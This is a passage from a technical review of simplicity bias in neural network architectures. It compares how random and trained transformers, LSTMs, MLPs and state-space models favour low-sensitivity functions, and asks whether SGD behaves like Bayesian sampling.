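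The preference also affects what trained networks learn. Teney and colleagues set a task with whole-number inputs from 0 to 15, in which the label depends on the remainder when their sum is divided by M. The label changes more often when M is smaller. ReLU networks fit the training data for M = 10, 7 and 4, but they got new inputs right only for M = 10, the easiest version. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions once the researchers tuned a constant that multiplies the input to each activation, and the harder versions needed a larger constant. Other activations failed whatever the constant. Matching the complexity of the target therefore helps, but an architecture's bias can't be fully described by a single number.

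In another test, shuffling the weights within each layer of trained ReLU networks made them compute simple functions again, so their learned complexity must have depended on the precise arrangement of the weights. Networks with tanh or sine activations kept some of their complexity after shuffling, because training had also made some of their weights larger.

### Random transformers

For transformers, Teney and colleagues generated text from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They gave each of 1,000 copies new random weights and one random starting token, then let it add its most likely next token until it had produced 100. The sequences were more compressible than random ones, as Goldblum and colleagues had already reported in 2023. Swapping parts had effects similar to those in MLPs. Replacing GELU with ReLU lowered complexity, while replacing it with tanh or sine,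 or using a larger scaling factor after normalisation, raised it. Extra depth magnified these differences. Teney and colleagues conclude that transformers inherit the bias from their building blocks, with attention raising complexity and GELU, normalisation and residual connections lowering it.

A more recent finding suggests that part of this compressibility arises because untrained transformers are partly insensitive to their input, which is a rather trivial way of being simple. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random sequences to untrained models with about 50,000 possible tokens and recorded which token each model ranked highest. The most common top-ranked token came first 2.6% to 6.75% of the time in small GPT-2 models, and up to 10.2% of the time in a version with 1.2 billion parameters. Which token it was depended on the random seed. GELU outputs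 are mostly positive or close to zero, so they push the representations of all inputs in a common direction, and attention strengthens the effect by averaging over positions.

Li and colleagues' figures show a large difference between architectures, although they describe the effect as robust across them. In a small model in the style of LLaMA-2, the favourite token came up only 0.06% to 0.09% of the time. LLaMA-2 has gated MLPs and a different form of normalisation. Gating could be responsible, which would fit the component table, but the comparison changes more than one component at a time.

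### What the table predicts for state-space models

Mamba has components from both ends of the table. Its residual connections, normalisation and ReLU-like activation should keep complexity low, but its many multiplications between signals should raise it. Because B and C depend on the input, the output of the recurrence contains products of three input-dependent factors, and the gate multiplies these by a fourth. S4's recurrence has no such products, so if the rest of the network is the same, S4 should have a stronger bias towards simplicity.

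We can't add up the entries, because they give the direction of each effect but not its size. The best guide to Mamba is the transformer, which also combines multiplication (in attention) with residual connections and normalisation, and which produces compressible sequences when untrained. Mamba at its usual initialisation therefore probably favours simple functions too, though it's much less clear whether its bias is as strong as a transformer's. An LSTM should have a weaker bias, because it has tanh, three gates and neither residual connections between layers nor normalisation. Sensitivity measurements on random networks also suggest this.

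Recurrence could also amplify small differences at each step, since a state that passes through thousands of steps is in some ways like a very deep network. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) proves that small differences don't grow exponentially in Mamba. Each step multiplies the old state by factors between 0 and 1, so the effect of a small change doesn't build up over time. The proof covers the recurrence within a layer, but not what happens as signals pass through many gated layers.

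There appears to be no direct measurement of P(f), or of any of these complexity scores, for random Mamba-type networks. The closest results concern other quantities:

- Chen and Chen (2025), in *Aligning Inductive Bias for Data-Efficient Generalization in State Space Models*, show that models with fixed matrices, such as S4, need fewer examples to learn patterns at the frequencies they amplify from the start. *Tuning Frequency Bias of State Space Models* (2024) adds that the standard starting values favour slow patterns. But these are frequencies of the input signal over time. A function can be a very simple rule about a fast signal.
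- *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) reports the probabilities that an untrained Mamba gave to strings of a's and b's. Strings that obeyed one of the two rules of a small artificial language got the most. This suggests an uneven prior, but the strings were only eight letters long and the experiment didn't measure complexity.
- *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) varied the size of the initial weights on a task where the trained model could arrive at either of two rules. With large weights Mamba learned neither, and with small weights it nearly always favoured the same one. Transformers had shown a similar dependence on initial weights. That fits the table's entry on weight size, although it concerns trained models.

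The missing experiment would be cheap. Someone could repeat the test with 1,000 random copies of GPT-2 on Mamba, with and without its gate.

### Learning the activation function from data

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for the activation function that best suits a given task by learning it from data. They represented the function as a spline, a curve made of straight segments between about 50 adjustable points, which can take almost any shape. An inner loop trained an MLP with the curve held fixed. An outer loop then adjusted the curve to improve the trained network's performance on held-out data, and training started again with new random weights.

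On four standard datasets of small images, activation functions that started as ReLU became very close to GELU. Accuracy barely improved, so the designs people had found by trial and error were already about as good as any similar function. Activation functions that started flat became wavelets (short bursts of oscillation), which look nothing like ReLU but classified the images equally well.

The result changed when the network had to output the class of the same images as a number on a scale instead of choosing among ten labels. The learned activation functions became jagged and improved accuracy considerably, from 53.1% to 57.2% in one set of runs on pictures of clothing. The more accurate networks also computed more complex functions, as measured by how much the output goes up and down along a line between two inputs. On 16 datasets of tabular data, where MLPs often lose to decision trees,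 learned activations closed the gap. In such data, small changes in an input, such as the day of the week, can have abrupt effects, so the smoothness that ReLU encourages is a disadvantage.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues extended the idea to small transformers in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026). They replaced the GELU in the MLP layers and the softmax in attention with splines. They trained these splines on held-out data, sharing them across several models with different seeds. Then they froze the splines and trained new models from scratch in the ordinary way.

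On the algorithmic tasks of adding four-digit numbers and nested arithmetic with remainders, the new models converged two to three times faster than a standard transformer trained at its highest stable learning rate, and they varied less between seeds. Most of the benefit came from the curve in the MLP layers rather than the one in attention. The benefit rarely carried over to other tasks, and curves tuned for one task often made a model worse than a standard transformer on another. The exceptions were closely related tasks, such as adding numbers written forwards and backwards.

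On natural language and computer code, by contrast, the gains were small, and curves learned on one dataset worked about as well on the others. On FineWeb, a large collection of web text, a curve learned with a two-layer model lowered the loss of a 12-layer model with 162 million parameters from 3.72 to 3.68. Attempts to improve on softmax mostly failed, and curves that began as softmax changed little, which suggests that softmax is close to a local optimum. Curves that began as GELU moved away from it and did slightly better, so GELU is not close to one.

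The poor transfer seems consistent with the 2025 work, in which a single activation learned on 22 algorithmic tasks at once reached 61.5% average accuracy, against 19.9% for ReLU. Those 22 tasks all had the same form, a two-number operation with a label as the answer, while the later set ranged from matching brackets to searching a list. In both studies, similar tasks seem to favour similar biases. The 2026 experiments didn't measure the complexity of what the models learned, so they show that different tasks favour different biases, but not that those biases always differ in simplicity.

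### Did designers select for simplicity?

Teney and colleagues suspect that ReLU, residual connections and normalisation became popular because they suit real data. They think researchers unknowingly selected for simplicity bias by trying many designs and keeping those that worked on photographs and text. Some researchers now select for it deliberately. *SimBa* (2024), for example, defines an architecture's simplicity score as the average of 1/complexity over random weights, and uses it to compare designs for reinforcement learning.

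The learned activations support this account to some extent. An automatic search for the activation functions that generalise best ended up near commonly used ones for image classification, but not for the numerical version of the same task. Similarly, standard transformers are much closer to a local optimum for language than for arithmetic, as we'd expect if designers had tuned them on language and images. The wavelets fit this account less well, because they show that ReLU-like functions aren't the only ones that suit image data. Habit and the starting point of the search must have mattered too.

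The usual explanation for the use of these components is that they make deep networks trainable. A slope κ′(1) of 1 keeps neighbouring inputs from merging or moving far apart, and it also lets information pass well through many layers during training. Di Lillo and colleagues point out that their ReLU case corresponds to this condition, known as the "edge of chaos". Designers who cared only about training deep networks would therefore also have picked ReLU, and would have got the bias towards low frequencies as a side effect. So we can't infer from the components' popularity whether designers selected for trainability or for this bias.

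On either account, the agreement between popular architectures is weaker evidence than it looks. ResNets, transformers and Mamba share parts, and people kept all of them because they did well on similar data, so they are not independent samples of the possible networks. If they all favour simple functions, that is evidence about designs selected in this way. A design selected mainly for exact arithmetic might well have a different bias.

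## How strongly transformers, recurrent networks and MLPs prefer simple functions

Two architectures can both favour simple functions and still differ a great deal in how strongly they do so. To compare them we need a measure that works for both. Most of the research that sets transformers against recurrent networks and MLPs uses sensitivity, the chance that a random bit flip changes the output:

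S(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x⁽ⁱ⁾)]

Here x is a random string of n bits, i is a random position, and x⁽ⁱ⁾ is x with bit i flipped. For full parity, every flip changes the output, so S = 1. If a function depends on only 4 of 40 bits, S is at most 4/40 = 0.1, because flipping any other bit leaves the output unchanged. "Sparse parity", the parity of just those 4 bits, reaches this maximum. For a function picked at random from all possible ones, S is about 1/2, because its outputs on x and x⁽ⁱ⁾ are independent random bits.

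Unlike Lempel-Ziv complexity, sensitivity doesn't depend on the order in which we list the inputs, and we can estimate it from a sample of strings when there are too many to list. But it measures only one kind of simplicity, since parity has the highest possible sensitivity despite its short description.

### Random transformers and random LSTMs

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) made the original comparison in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*. They drew random weights for transformers and LSTMs from four distributions and measured the sensitivity of the resulting functions, mostly on strings of 20 bits. Two distributions produce large weights, one uniform between −10 and 10 and the other Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10. The other two are versions of Xavier initialisation, a common way to set weights before training that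 gives wider layers smaller weights. In a layer of 256 units, the Gaussian version has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so its weights are typically 160 times smaller than those from the other Gaussian.

With large weights, most transformers had a sensitivity close to 0, while LSTMs scored much higher, though still below the 1/2 of a random function. Even 12-layer transformers were far more skewed towards low sensitivity than one-layer recurrent networks. But with Xavier initialisation, which people actually use to start training, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower.

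We would expect the gap at large weights, since only the transformer, of the two architectures, has layer normalisation. Bhattamishra and colleagues also noticed that attention in their random transformers was close to "hard", with one position receiving nearly all the attention. Transformers with hard attention can compute only those functions that circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers can compute, and such circuits have low average sensitivity.

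They also ran a test that comes close to measuring P(f) for a single function, parity. There are 2³² functions of five bits, so a uniform draw would pick parity about once in 4.3 billion tries. About one in 30,000 of 10 million small LSTMs with uniformly drawn weights computed parity, over 100,000 times the rate under a uniform prior. None of 10 million transformers computed it.

This result complicates the claim that LSTMs have a weaker simplicity bias. An LSTM reads one bit at a time, and a machine that works this way needs only two states, "odd so far" and "even so far", to compute parity. Parity is therefore simple if we measure simplicity by the size of the smallest such machine, and random LSTMs favour it heavily. Transformers have a stronger bias than LSTMs towards low sensitivity, but not necessarily towards simplicity by other measures.

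### Training on the same data

Bhattamishra and colleagues next trained both architectures on random labels. Each of their 20 datasets had 1,000 random strings of 40 bits, and they trained each architecture 100 times until it got every label right. The labels give no information about the other trillion or so strings, so a network's outputs on those reflect its own bias. Both architectures started from Xavier weights, with a fairly small difference in sensitivity, but after training the transformers' functions were much less sensitive than the LSTMs'.

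They then used targets with a real pattern. On sparse parity with 4 relevant bits out of 40 and 30,000 training examples, transformers generalised well. LSTMs also fitted the training set perfectly, but did little better than guessing on new strings. On full 40-bit parity, LSTMs learned the rule easily, while transformers struggled even to fit the training data.

When the researchers flipped between 5% and 20% of the training labels for sparse parity, transformers still got every clean test string right. Their training accuracy levelled off at the share of labels that were correct, so they had learned the rule and not the errors, though some started to memorise the errors after much longer training. LSTMs memorised all the training labels, including the wrong ones. On long strings, they generalised poorly even when the target just copied one bit.

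Bhattamishra and colleagues explicitly decline to attribute the transformers' success to their preference for low sensitivity, and a simple example supports them. A function that outputs 1 on the training strings labelled 1 and 0 on everything else fits the training data perfectly. Its sensitivity is almost exactly 0, because 30,000 strings are a tiny fraction of 2⁴⁰, whereas the true rule has a sensitivity of 0.1. A learner whose only preference was for low average sensitivity would choose this useless function over the true rule. Transformers must therefore have some other preference as well, perhaps for functions that depend on few bits.

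The tasks may also suit one design better than the other. A two-state machine can compute full parity, but a recurrent network must keep track of its position to find 4 particular bits among 40. Two of their results also went against the general pattern. Transformers and LSTMs did about equally well on versions of the sparse tasks with strings of varying length. Trained transformers were no less sensitive than trained LSTMs on two collections of film reviews, which the models had to classify as positive or negative.

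### Why sensitive functions are hard for transformers

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to two components, attention and layer normalisation. The argument has four steps:

1. Attention dilutes each input bit. If the weights of the network stay fixed while the string gets longer, softmax spreads its attention over all n positions, and each gets a share of at most some constant times 1/n. Without layer normalisation, flipping one bit changes the output at any other position by an amount that shrinks like 1/n. For parity, the output has to change completely.
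2. Layer normalisation can undo the dilution. It divides the activations by their standard deviation, so if that is close to zero, it magnifies tiny differences. Chiang and Cholak used this in 2022 to build a transformer by hand that computes parity.
3. More sensitive functions need more magnification or larger weights. Let B(x) be the magnification on input x, multiplied over all layers, let C be a quantity that grows with the size of the weights, and let H be the number of attention heads (parallel copies of attention) in a layer. Then

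   C · E[B(x)²] ≥ n·S(f) / √(n log n) − H/n

For parity, S(f) is 1, and the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n. For a function that depends on only 4 bits, n·S(f) is at most 4, so the right-hand side falls towards zero and the bound imposes no constraint. Strong magnification is fragile because it requires a standard deviation very close to zero, and almost any small change to the weights increases that deviation. The magnification then collapses, and most of the sensitivity is lost.

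The final theorem quantifies this fragility. Suppose a transformer outputs +1 or −1, and we change its weights by a small random amount. For long inputs, the average squared change in its output is at least about S(f). This holds however small the change to the weights, apart from a correction that vanishes quickly as the network gets wider. Weights that compute parity on long strings are therefore isolated points, surrounded by weights that compute much less sensitive functions. This also explains why random transformers rarely compute sensitive functions.

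Layer normalisation allows high sensitivity here, although in random MLPs it kept functions from getting more complex as weights grew. The two findings are compatible because layer normalisation allows high sensitivity only at finely tuned weights, which random draws almost never produce.

Hahn and Rofin's experiments fit the theory. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much random changes to the weights disturbed the networks. For parity, the disturbance grew steadily with string length. For majority (whether there are more ones than zeros) and for copying the first bit, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. In training on parity at length 25, the disturbance rose sharply just as the network finally learned the function.

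They also let a transformer write down intermediate results, giving the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each step then depends only on the previous result and the next bit, so no step is very sensitive. The fragility disappeared, even at lengths around 300, which shows that parity is hard for transformers only when they must compute it in a single pass.

Hahn and Rofin list gaps in their theory. The theorems describe the limit of very long inputs and cover transformers in which every position can attend to every other, whereas most language models let a position attend only to earlier ones. The theorems also describe which weights compute which functions, but not how training changes the weights. The conclusion that training avoids sensitive functions therefore depends on assuming that gradient descent tends to find weights where small changes have little effect.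 This assumption is plausible, but they don't prove it.

Neither step of this argument requires attention. The first needs only an operation that averages over positions, so a layer that took a plain average would dilute each bit in the same way. The second needs normalisation, which many architectures have. The argument doesn't apply to an MLP, because an MLP gives every input bit its own weights and doesn't dilute any of them as strings get longer.

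### Images and text

In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) adapted the measure from bits to images and text. They added random noise to one patch of an image, or to the vector representing one token, and recorded how often the predicted class changed. They compared networks with similar training accuracy and measured sensitivity on the training data, so that differences in generalisation wouldn't distort the result.

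| Data | Transformers | Other architectures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.0014 and 0.0050 | ResNet-18 0.083; ConvMixer 0.083; DenseNet-121 0.367 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.0098 | convolutional network 0.045; MLPs 0.051 and 0.056 |
| ImageNet (large photographs), pretrained models | 0.019 | ConvNeXt 0.034 |
| MRPC (sentence pairs) | 0.002 | LSTM 0.15 |
| QQP (question pairs) | 0.03 | LSTM 0.09 |

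The transformers are the least sensitive models on every dataset, but the gap varies too much for a single number to describe how much stronger their simplicity bias is. The LSTM is 75 times as sensitive as the transformer on one text dataset and 3 times as sensitive on the other. On ImageNet, the convolutional network is less than twice as sensitive as the transformer. Two convolutional networks, DenseNet and ResNet, differ from each other by a factor of more than four on the same photographs.

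ConvMixer is the most informative comparison. It cuts the image into patches like a vision transformer but mixes them by convolution. It is still at least 16 times as sensitive as the transformers, so the use of patches can't explain the difference. However, ConvMixer also uses convolutions in place of a transformer's MLP, so the comparison doesn't isolate attention. Softmax doesn't seem to be essential, since sensitivity fell slightly further when Vasudeva and colleagues replaced it with ReLU in the language models.

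One of their experiments separates low sensitivity from sparsity, which often go together. They built artificial data that either of two rules could classify, one based on a few rare but reliable tokens and the other on many frequent ones. A single attention layer learned the rare-token rule when that rule was less sensitive, and the frequent-token rule when the researchers changed the data to make that one less sensitive.

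Their theorem is weaker evidence than the experiments that transformers differ from other architectures. It concerns attention without softmax, in a regime where very wide networks behave like kernel methods, and it shows that such models learn parities of few bits more easily than parities of many. It compares two parities only when both involve an odd number of bits or both involve an even number. It supports the claim that transformers are biased toward simple functions, but it doesn't establish whether their bias is stronger than an MLP's.

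The results on text also differ from those of Bhattamishra and colleagues, who found no such gap on film reviews. They replaced whole words or added noise, and took their measurements on held-out reviews. Vasudeva and colleagues first rescaled the token vectors to a standard size, and used training data. These choices or the datasets could explain the different results, so the evidence from text is weaker than the evidence from bits.

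### When the stronger bias is a handicap

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) added noise to the inputs rather than the labels. They computed each label from a clean string, then flipped some of the string's bits before showing it to the network. They wanted to know whether the network would learn the rule for clean strings.

Transformers did very well on sparse majority with an odd number of relevant bits. At modest noise, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs. Transformers also had an advantage on sparse parity. But for these functions, unlike most, the best way to predict the label from a noisy string is to apply the original rule to it.

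Take a function that outputs 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, and suppose noise flips each bit with probability 0.3. Even if we see three ones, the clean string had three ones with probability only 0.7³ ≈ 0.34. The best prediction is therefore always 0, and a learner that predicts noisy data perfectly well has learned nothing about the rule. For large random functions, Peters and colleagues derive the average sensitivity of the best predictor at noise rate p:

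S ≈ (1/π) · arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) )

This gives 0.5 without noise, falling to 0.43 at p = 0.1 and 0.24 at p = 0.3. Noise in the inputs makes the best available prediction simpler than the truth.

Transformers mostly failed on 3,200 random functions that each depend on a few input bits, even though their predictions on noisy data were close to optimal. This failure alone isn't evidence of simplicity bias, because any learner that minimises its error on noisy data would be drawn away from the true function. So Peters and colleagues constructed a "trap", a target for which a much less sensitive function predicts the noisy data almost equally well. Transformers moved towards the less sensitive function. When the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded sensitivity, some transformers learned the true function, but only when the strength of the reward was within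 a narrow range. LSTMs also failed, but by memorising the training data.

LSTMs have some simplicity bias, although Peters and colleagues describe them as being "without a simplicity bias". Random LSTMs are less sensitive than random functions at every weight distribution that Bhattamishra and colleagues tried, and with Xavier weights they are not far from transformers. Memorising noisy data shows only that a network's bias is too weak for the task, as it was in the σ = 8 networks that overfitted simple targets.

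MLPs seem to differ from transformers in a similar way. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained both on the parity of half the bits in a string, with a varying share of wrong labels. Transformers tolerated wrong labels better. MLPs were better at learning parities of many bits, and with 80,000 clean examples they reliably learned the task for strings of up to 22 bits. Paren concludes that transformers have the stronger simplicity bias.

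The comparison can't establish this, because the networks differed in much more than architecture. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP. It was also trained with weight decay and dropout, two standard methods of discouraging memorisation, while the MLP used neither. These methods alone could make the transformer more tolerant of wrong labels. Paren acknowledges the mismatch and presents the results as a contrast between two set-ups rather than a head-to-head evaluation.

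Some of the transformer's failures also came from too little training rather than a preference for simple functions. With 80,000 examples of 18 bits and a fixed number of training steps, it got only 50.6% of its training labels right, so it hadn't fitted the data at all. With ten times as many steps, it learned the rule perfectly.

From 8,000 clean examples out of 65,536 possible strings, both architectures learned the parity of 8 bits out of 16 and got new strings right. This agreement may be the most useful result for comparing them. The target has a sensitivity of 0.5, the same as a random function, so low sensitivity can't be why either architecture learned it, and both must share some other preference for structured rules.

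### Preferences that come from the data

Language models can also pick up a rule from examples in their prompt, without any change to their weights. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) studied which rule a model picks when several fit. They trained transformers on simple random sequences, where the probabilities for the next symbol depended only on the last symbol, and complex ones, where they depended on the last three. A complex process can reproduce any simple one, so the models could have used three symbols for every sequence, but they used one for simple sequences and three for complex ones.

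An ideal statistician would do the same. For a sequence X of length T with V possible symbols, the log-probability of X under the type that looks back s symbols is roughly

log p(X | s) ≈ (best fit to X) − ½ Vˢ(V − 1) log T

The second term penalizes a type for the number of probabilities it leaves unspecified. With three symbols and a sequence of length 300, the penalty is about 17 for s = 1 and 154 for s = 3. If both types fit equally well, this difference strongly favors s = 1, the simpler type.

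This preference doesn't come from the architecture alone. When Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on complex sequences, the models no longer used the simple rule on simple sequences. Models trained on both types had learned from that mixture to weigh one against the other. GPT-4 also favoured the simpler rule when its prompt fitted both "copy the first bit" (sensitivity 0.2 for five-bit strings) and "take the majority of three bits" (0.3). But GPT-4 was trained on a vast amount of text in which simple explanations tend to be right, so its choice is weak evidence of what attention or any other component contributes.

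### Cannot compute, or unlikely to learn

Transformers can fail on parity because of an inductive bias or because they cannot compute it, depending on the length of the string. Some transformers learn parity at length 25, so the architecture can compute it at that length, and it often fails because the right weights are hard to find.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves much stronger limits for strings of unlimited length. Layer normalisation usually adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, and if each answer must clear a fixed margin of confidence, no fixed transformer can compute any non-constant function on strings of every length, even one that only copies the first bit.

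Without the constant, some sensitive functions become possible, but random weights almost never produce them. Kövér and colleagues count insensitive strings, meaning those on which no single bit flip changes the output. A random function has one insensitive string on average. For a random transformer that is wide enough for its depth, the number grows at least as a power of the length once strings are long enough. Parity and copying the first bit have no insensitive strings, so random transformers almost surely compute neither on very long inputs. The researchers also found that most strings were insensitive for random transformers under all four weight distributions they tried.

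Copying the first bit has very low average sensitivity, and transformers learn it reliably at moderate lengths. The theorem therefore predicts the results of ordinary training poorly, but it shows that average sensitivity doesn't fully capture what makes a function hard for a transformer. Majority has a huge number of insensitive strings, so the theorem doesn't exclude it, and transformers learn it well.

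LSTMs can compute sparse parity, since they learn the version with 4 relevant bits out of 20. With 40 bits, they fit the training data using a different rule, so the failure clearly comes from their bias rather than a limit on what they can represent.

### State-space models

None of these sensitivity comparisons includes a state-space model. Because such models are recurrent, we might expect them to find parity as easy as LSTMs do, but their linear update gets in the way. The natural method is to keep a number in the state and flip its sign at every 1:

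hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁, with aₜ = −1 if the bit is 1 and aₜ = +1 if it is 0

S4 can't track parity by flipping the sign of its state at each 1, because the factors that multiply its state don't depend on the input. Mamba's factors do, but they lie between 0 and 1, so they can shrink the state but never flip its sign. A Mamba layer could instead count the ones and leave later layers to tell odd counts from even counts. Those layers would have to compute a function that alternates with every extra 1, which gets harder as the string gets longer. The same obstacle applies to other state tracking in which each input has to reverse or rearrange what the state holds. If Mamba does badly on long parities, the cause may be a limit on what it can compute rather than a preference for insensitive functions.

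State-space models have a known frequency bias. At their usual starting values, they respond more strongly to slow input signals. A state made of a single number shows why. Let hₜ = 0.9hₜ₋₁ + uₜ. If the input is always 1, the state settles at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the input alternates between +1 and −1, the state swings only between about +0.53 and −0.53. The response to a constant signal is therefore 19 times as strong as the response to the fastest possible one. Training can change this bias by changing the factor 0.9. Frequency bias differs from what Teney and colleagues call spectral bias, the tendency of training to fit the low-frequency parts of the *target function* first.

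In the same state, an input from 50 steps ago has a weight of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so flipping it will rarely change the output. On long strings this should give the state-space model a low average sensitivity, because old inputs have little effect, whereas attention dilutes the effect of every position. Vasudeva and colleagues found a similar pattern in LSTMs, which were most sensitive to the latest tokens. But low sensitivity is only a prediction for layers with short memories, and Mamba can learn to keep a token in its state for longer.

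Even within the family, the strength of the bias matters for performance. Yu and colleagues found that S4 is more continuous in time than Mamba's core. They also scored datasets for smoothness, meaning how similar neighbouring elements are. The more continuous models did better relative to the others, including transformers, on smoother data.

### A common direction

At ordinary initial weights, both transformers and LSTMs compute functions far less sensitive than random ones, and MLPs favour simple functions by several related measures. This is good evidence that all three designs are biased towards simplicity, but state-space models have not yet been tested directly. The strength of the bias varies with the architecture, the size of the weights, the length of the input and the dataset, and the ranking of architectures can change with the measure, as it does for five-bit parity. A result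 about how strongly transformers avoid sensitive functions therefore can't be carried over to an LSTM or to Mamba, even if all of them are biased in the same direction.

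## What training adds, and whether architectures learn in the same order

The prior P(f) describes networks with random weights, but people use trained ones. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on that batch. When many functions fit the training data, SGD may favour some of them because they fill most of the space of weights, or because of the path it takes through that space. In the first case, P(f) would already account for most of an architecture's bias. In the second, two architectures with the same prior could still learn different functions.

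### Training compared with random sampling

Imagine drawing random weights again and again and keeping only the networks that get every training example right. Among these, the share that compute f is the Bayesian posterior. For a function that fits the training set S, it is

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the probability that a random network fits S. Dividing by P(S) doesn't change how likely the fitting functions are relative to each other, so the posterior inherits its bias from the prior. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared it with P_SGD(f | S), the probability that training from a random start ends at f.

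To estimate P_SGD, they trained the same network between 10,000 and a million times from different initial weights. They stopped each run once the network made no training errors and recorded how it labelled a small test set, usually 100 images. They counted two networks as computing the same function if these labels matched. Drawing random networks until one fit 10,000 images was infeasible, so they estimated the posterior with the Gaussian approximation for infinitely wide networks.

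In the main experiment, an MLP learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Of the roughly 10³⁰ ways to label 100 test images, the same few tens made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for each of these labelings typically agreed within a factor of ten. The 913 labelings that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of SGD's total probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. Labelings found with the neural tangent kernel, a standard theory of gradient descent in very wide networks, accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's.

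Mingard and colleagues also found a strong correlation for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and a "reasonable" one for an LSTM on film reviews. When they added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small patch, to a convolutional network, the most accurate function became more probable under both methods. So at least one difference between architectures carried over from the prior to trained networks. They did not test transformers or state-space models.

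Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because any two methods that mislabel about 2% of images will put most of their probability on labellings with few errors. A more informative test is whether they mislabel the same images. Errors on different images were almost independent, so the chances of mislabelling each of the 100 images roughly determine the probability of every function. The agreement therefore mostly means that SGD and random sampling tend to mislabel the same images, which is to be expected when some digits are written so badly that almost any learner would struggle with them.

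The agreement also broke down when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. Average test error was then 5.8% for the posterior and 13.4% for the trained networks. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of what training produced. Mingard and colleagues suggest that training is more likely to find a function that occupies a larger region of weight space, but that this effect outweighs other influences only if the regions differ in size by many orders of magnitude. The regions differ less in size when the networks have to fit wrong labels.

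Even with clean labels, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. A higher learning rate (the size of each step) reversed part of this increase. The researchers think the prior explains why networks generalise at all, while training choices such as these explain only small differences in how well they do so.

### The volume hypothesis

In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis. It holds that, among all the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill a much larger volume than those that don't, so SGD is more likely to land on them. If that is right, a network with weights picked at random from those that fit the data should typically do about as well on new data as one trained with SGD.

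The direct test of what training adds is to guess weights at random until a network fits the data, as Peleg and Hein (2024) did in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. The number of guesses needed grows very quickly with the amount of data. A random function gets all n yes-or-no labels right with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which for 32 examples is about one in 4.3 billion. Random networks can be even less likely to fit a small training set because they tend to give every input the same label.

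Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) summarise the dispute in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and found that random fits generalised worse than SGD. They attributed Chiang and colleagues' contrary result to how the weights were initialised and the loss normalised. But Yang and colleagues (2026) used much more data, along with simulation methods from molecular dynamics, and found that typical fits often matched or beat carefully tuned SGD. In one of their examples, however, the effect disappeared in very wide networks. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, had also found high test accuracy among typical fits, for a small MLP classifying points on spirals.

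Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement, so they studied training sets of intermediate size. Each weight in their networks is either +1 or −1, which makes the number of possible networks finite. They wanted to know g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. To estimate it, they used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics for counting states too rare to find by random sampling:

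1. Start from some setting of the weights, with the same guess of g for every pair (A, Q).
2. Flip a few random weights and measure the new accuracies, A′ and Q′. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)), which steers the walk towards pairs that have seemed rare so far.
3. Multiply the guess for the current pair by a factor, initially 2.718, and count the visit.
4. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace the factor with its square root, reset the counts and continue. Stop when the factor is almost 1.

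By then the walk visits each pair in proportion to its true number of settings divided by the current guess of that number, so if it visits all pairs equally often, the guesses are proportional to the true numbers. A random network with perfect training accuracy would almost certainly have the test accuracy with the largest g among such networks. The longest run took 645 hours.

The table shows test accuracy in per cent for a random fit, gradient descent on the whole training set at once, and SGD, in that order.

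| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
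| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Training beats a random fit by a wide margin with 30 images and by a much smaller one with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias matters more as data accumulate. This fits the earlier observation by Mingard and colleagues that SGD and the posterior agreed more closely when the training set was larger.

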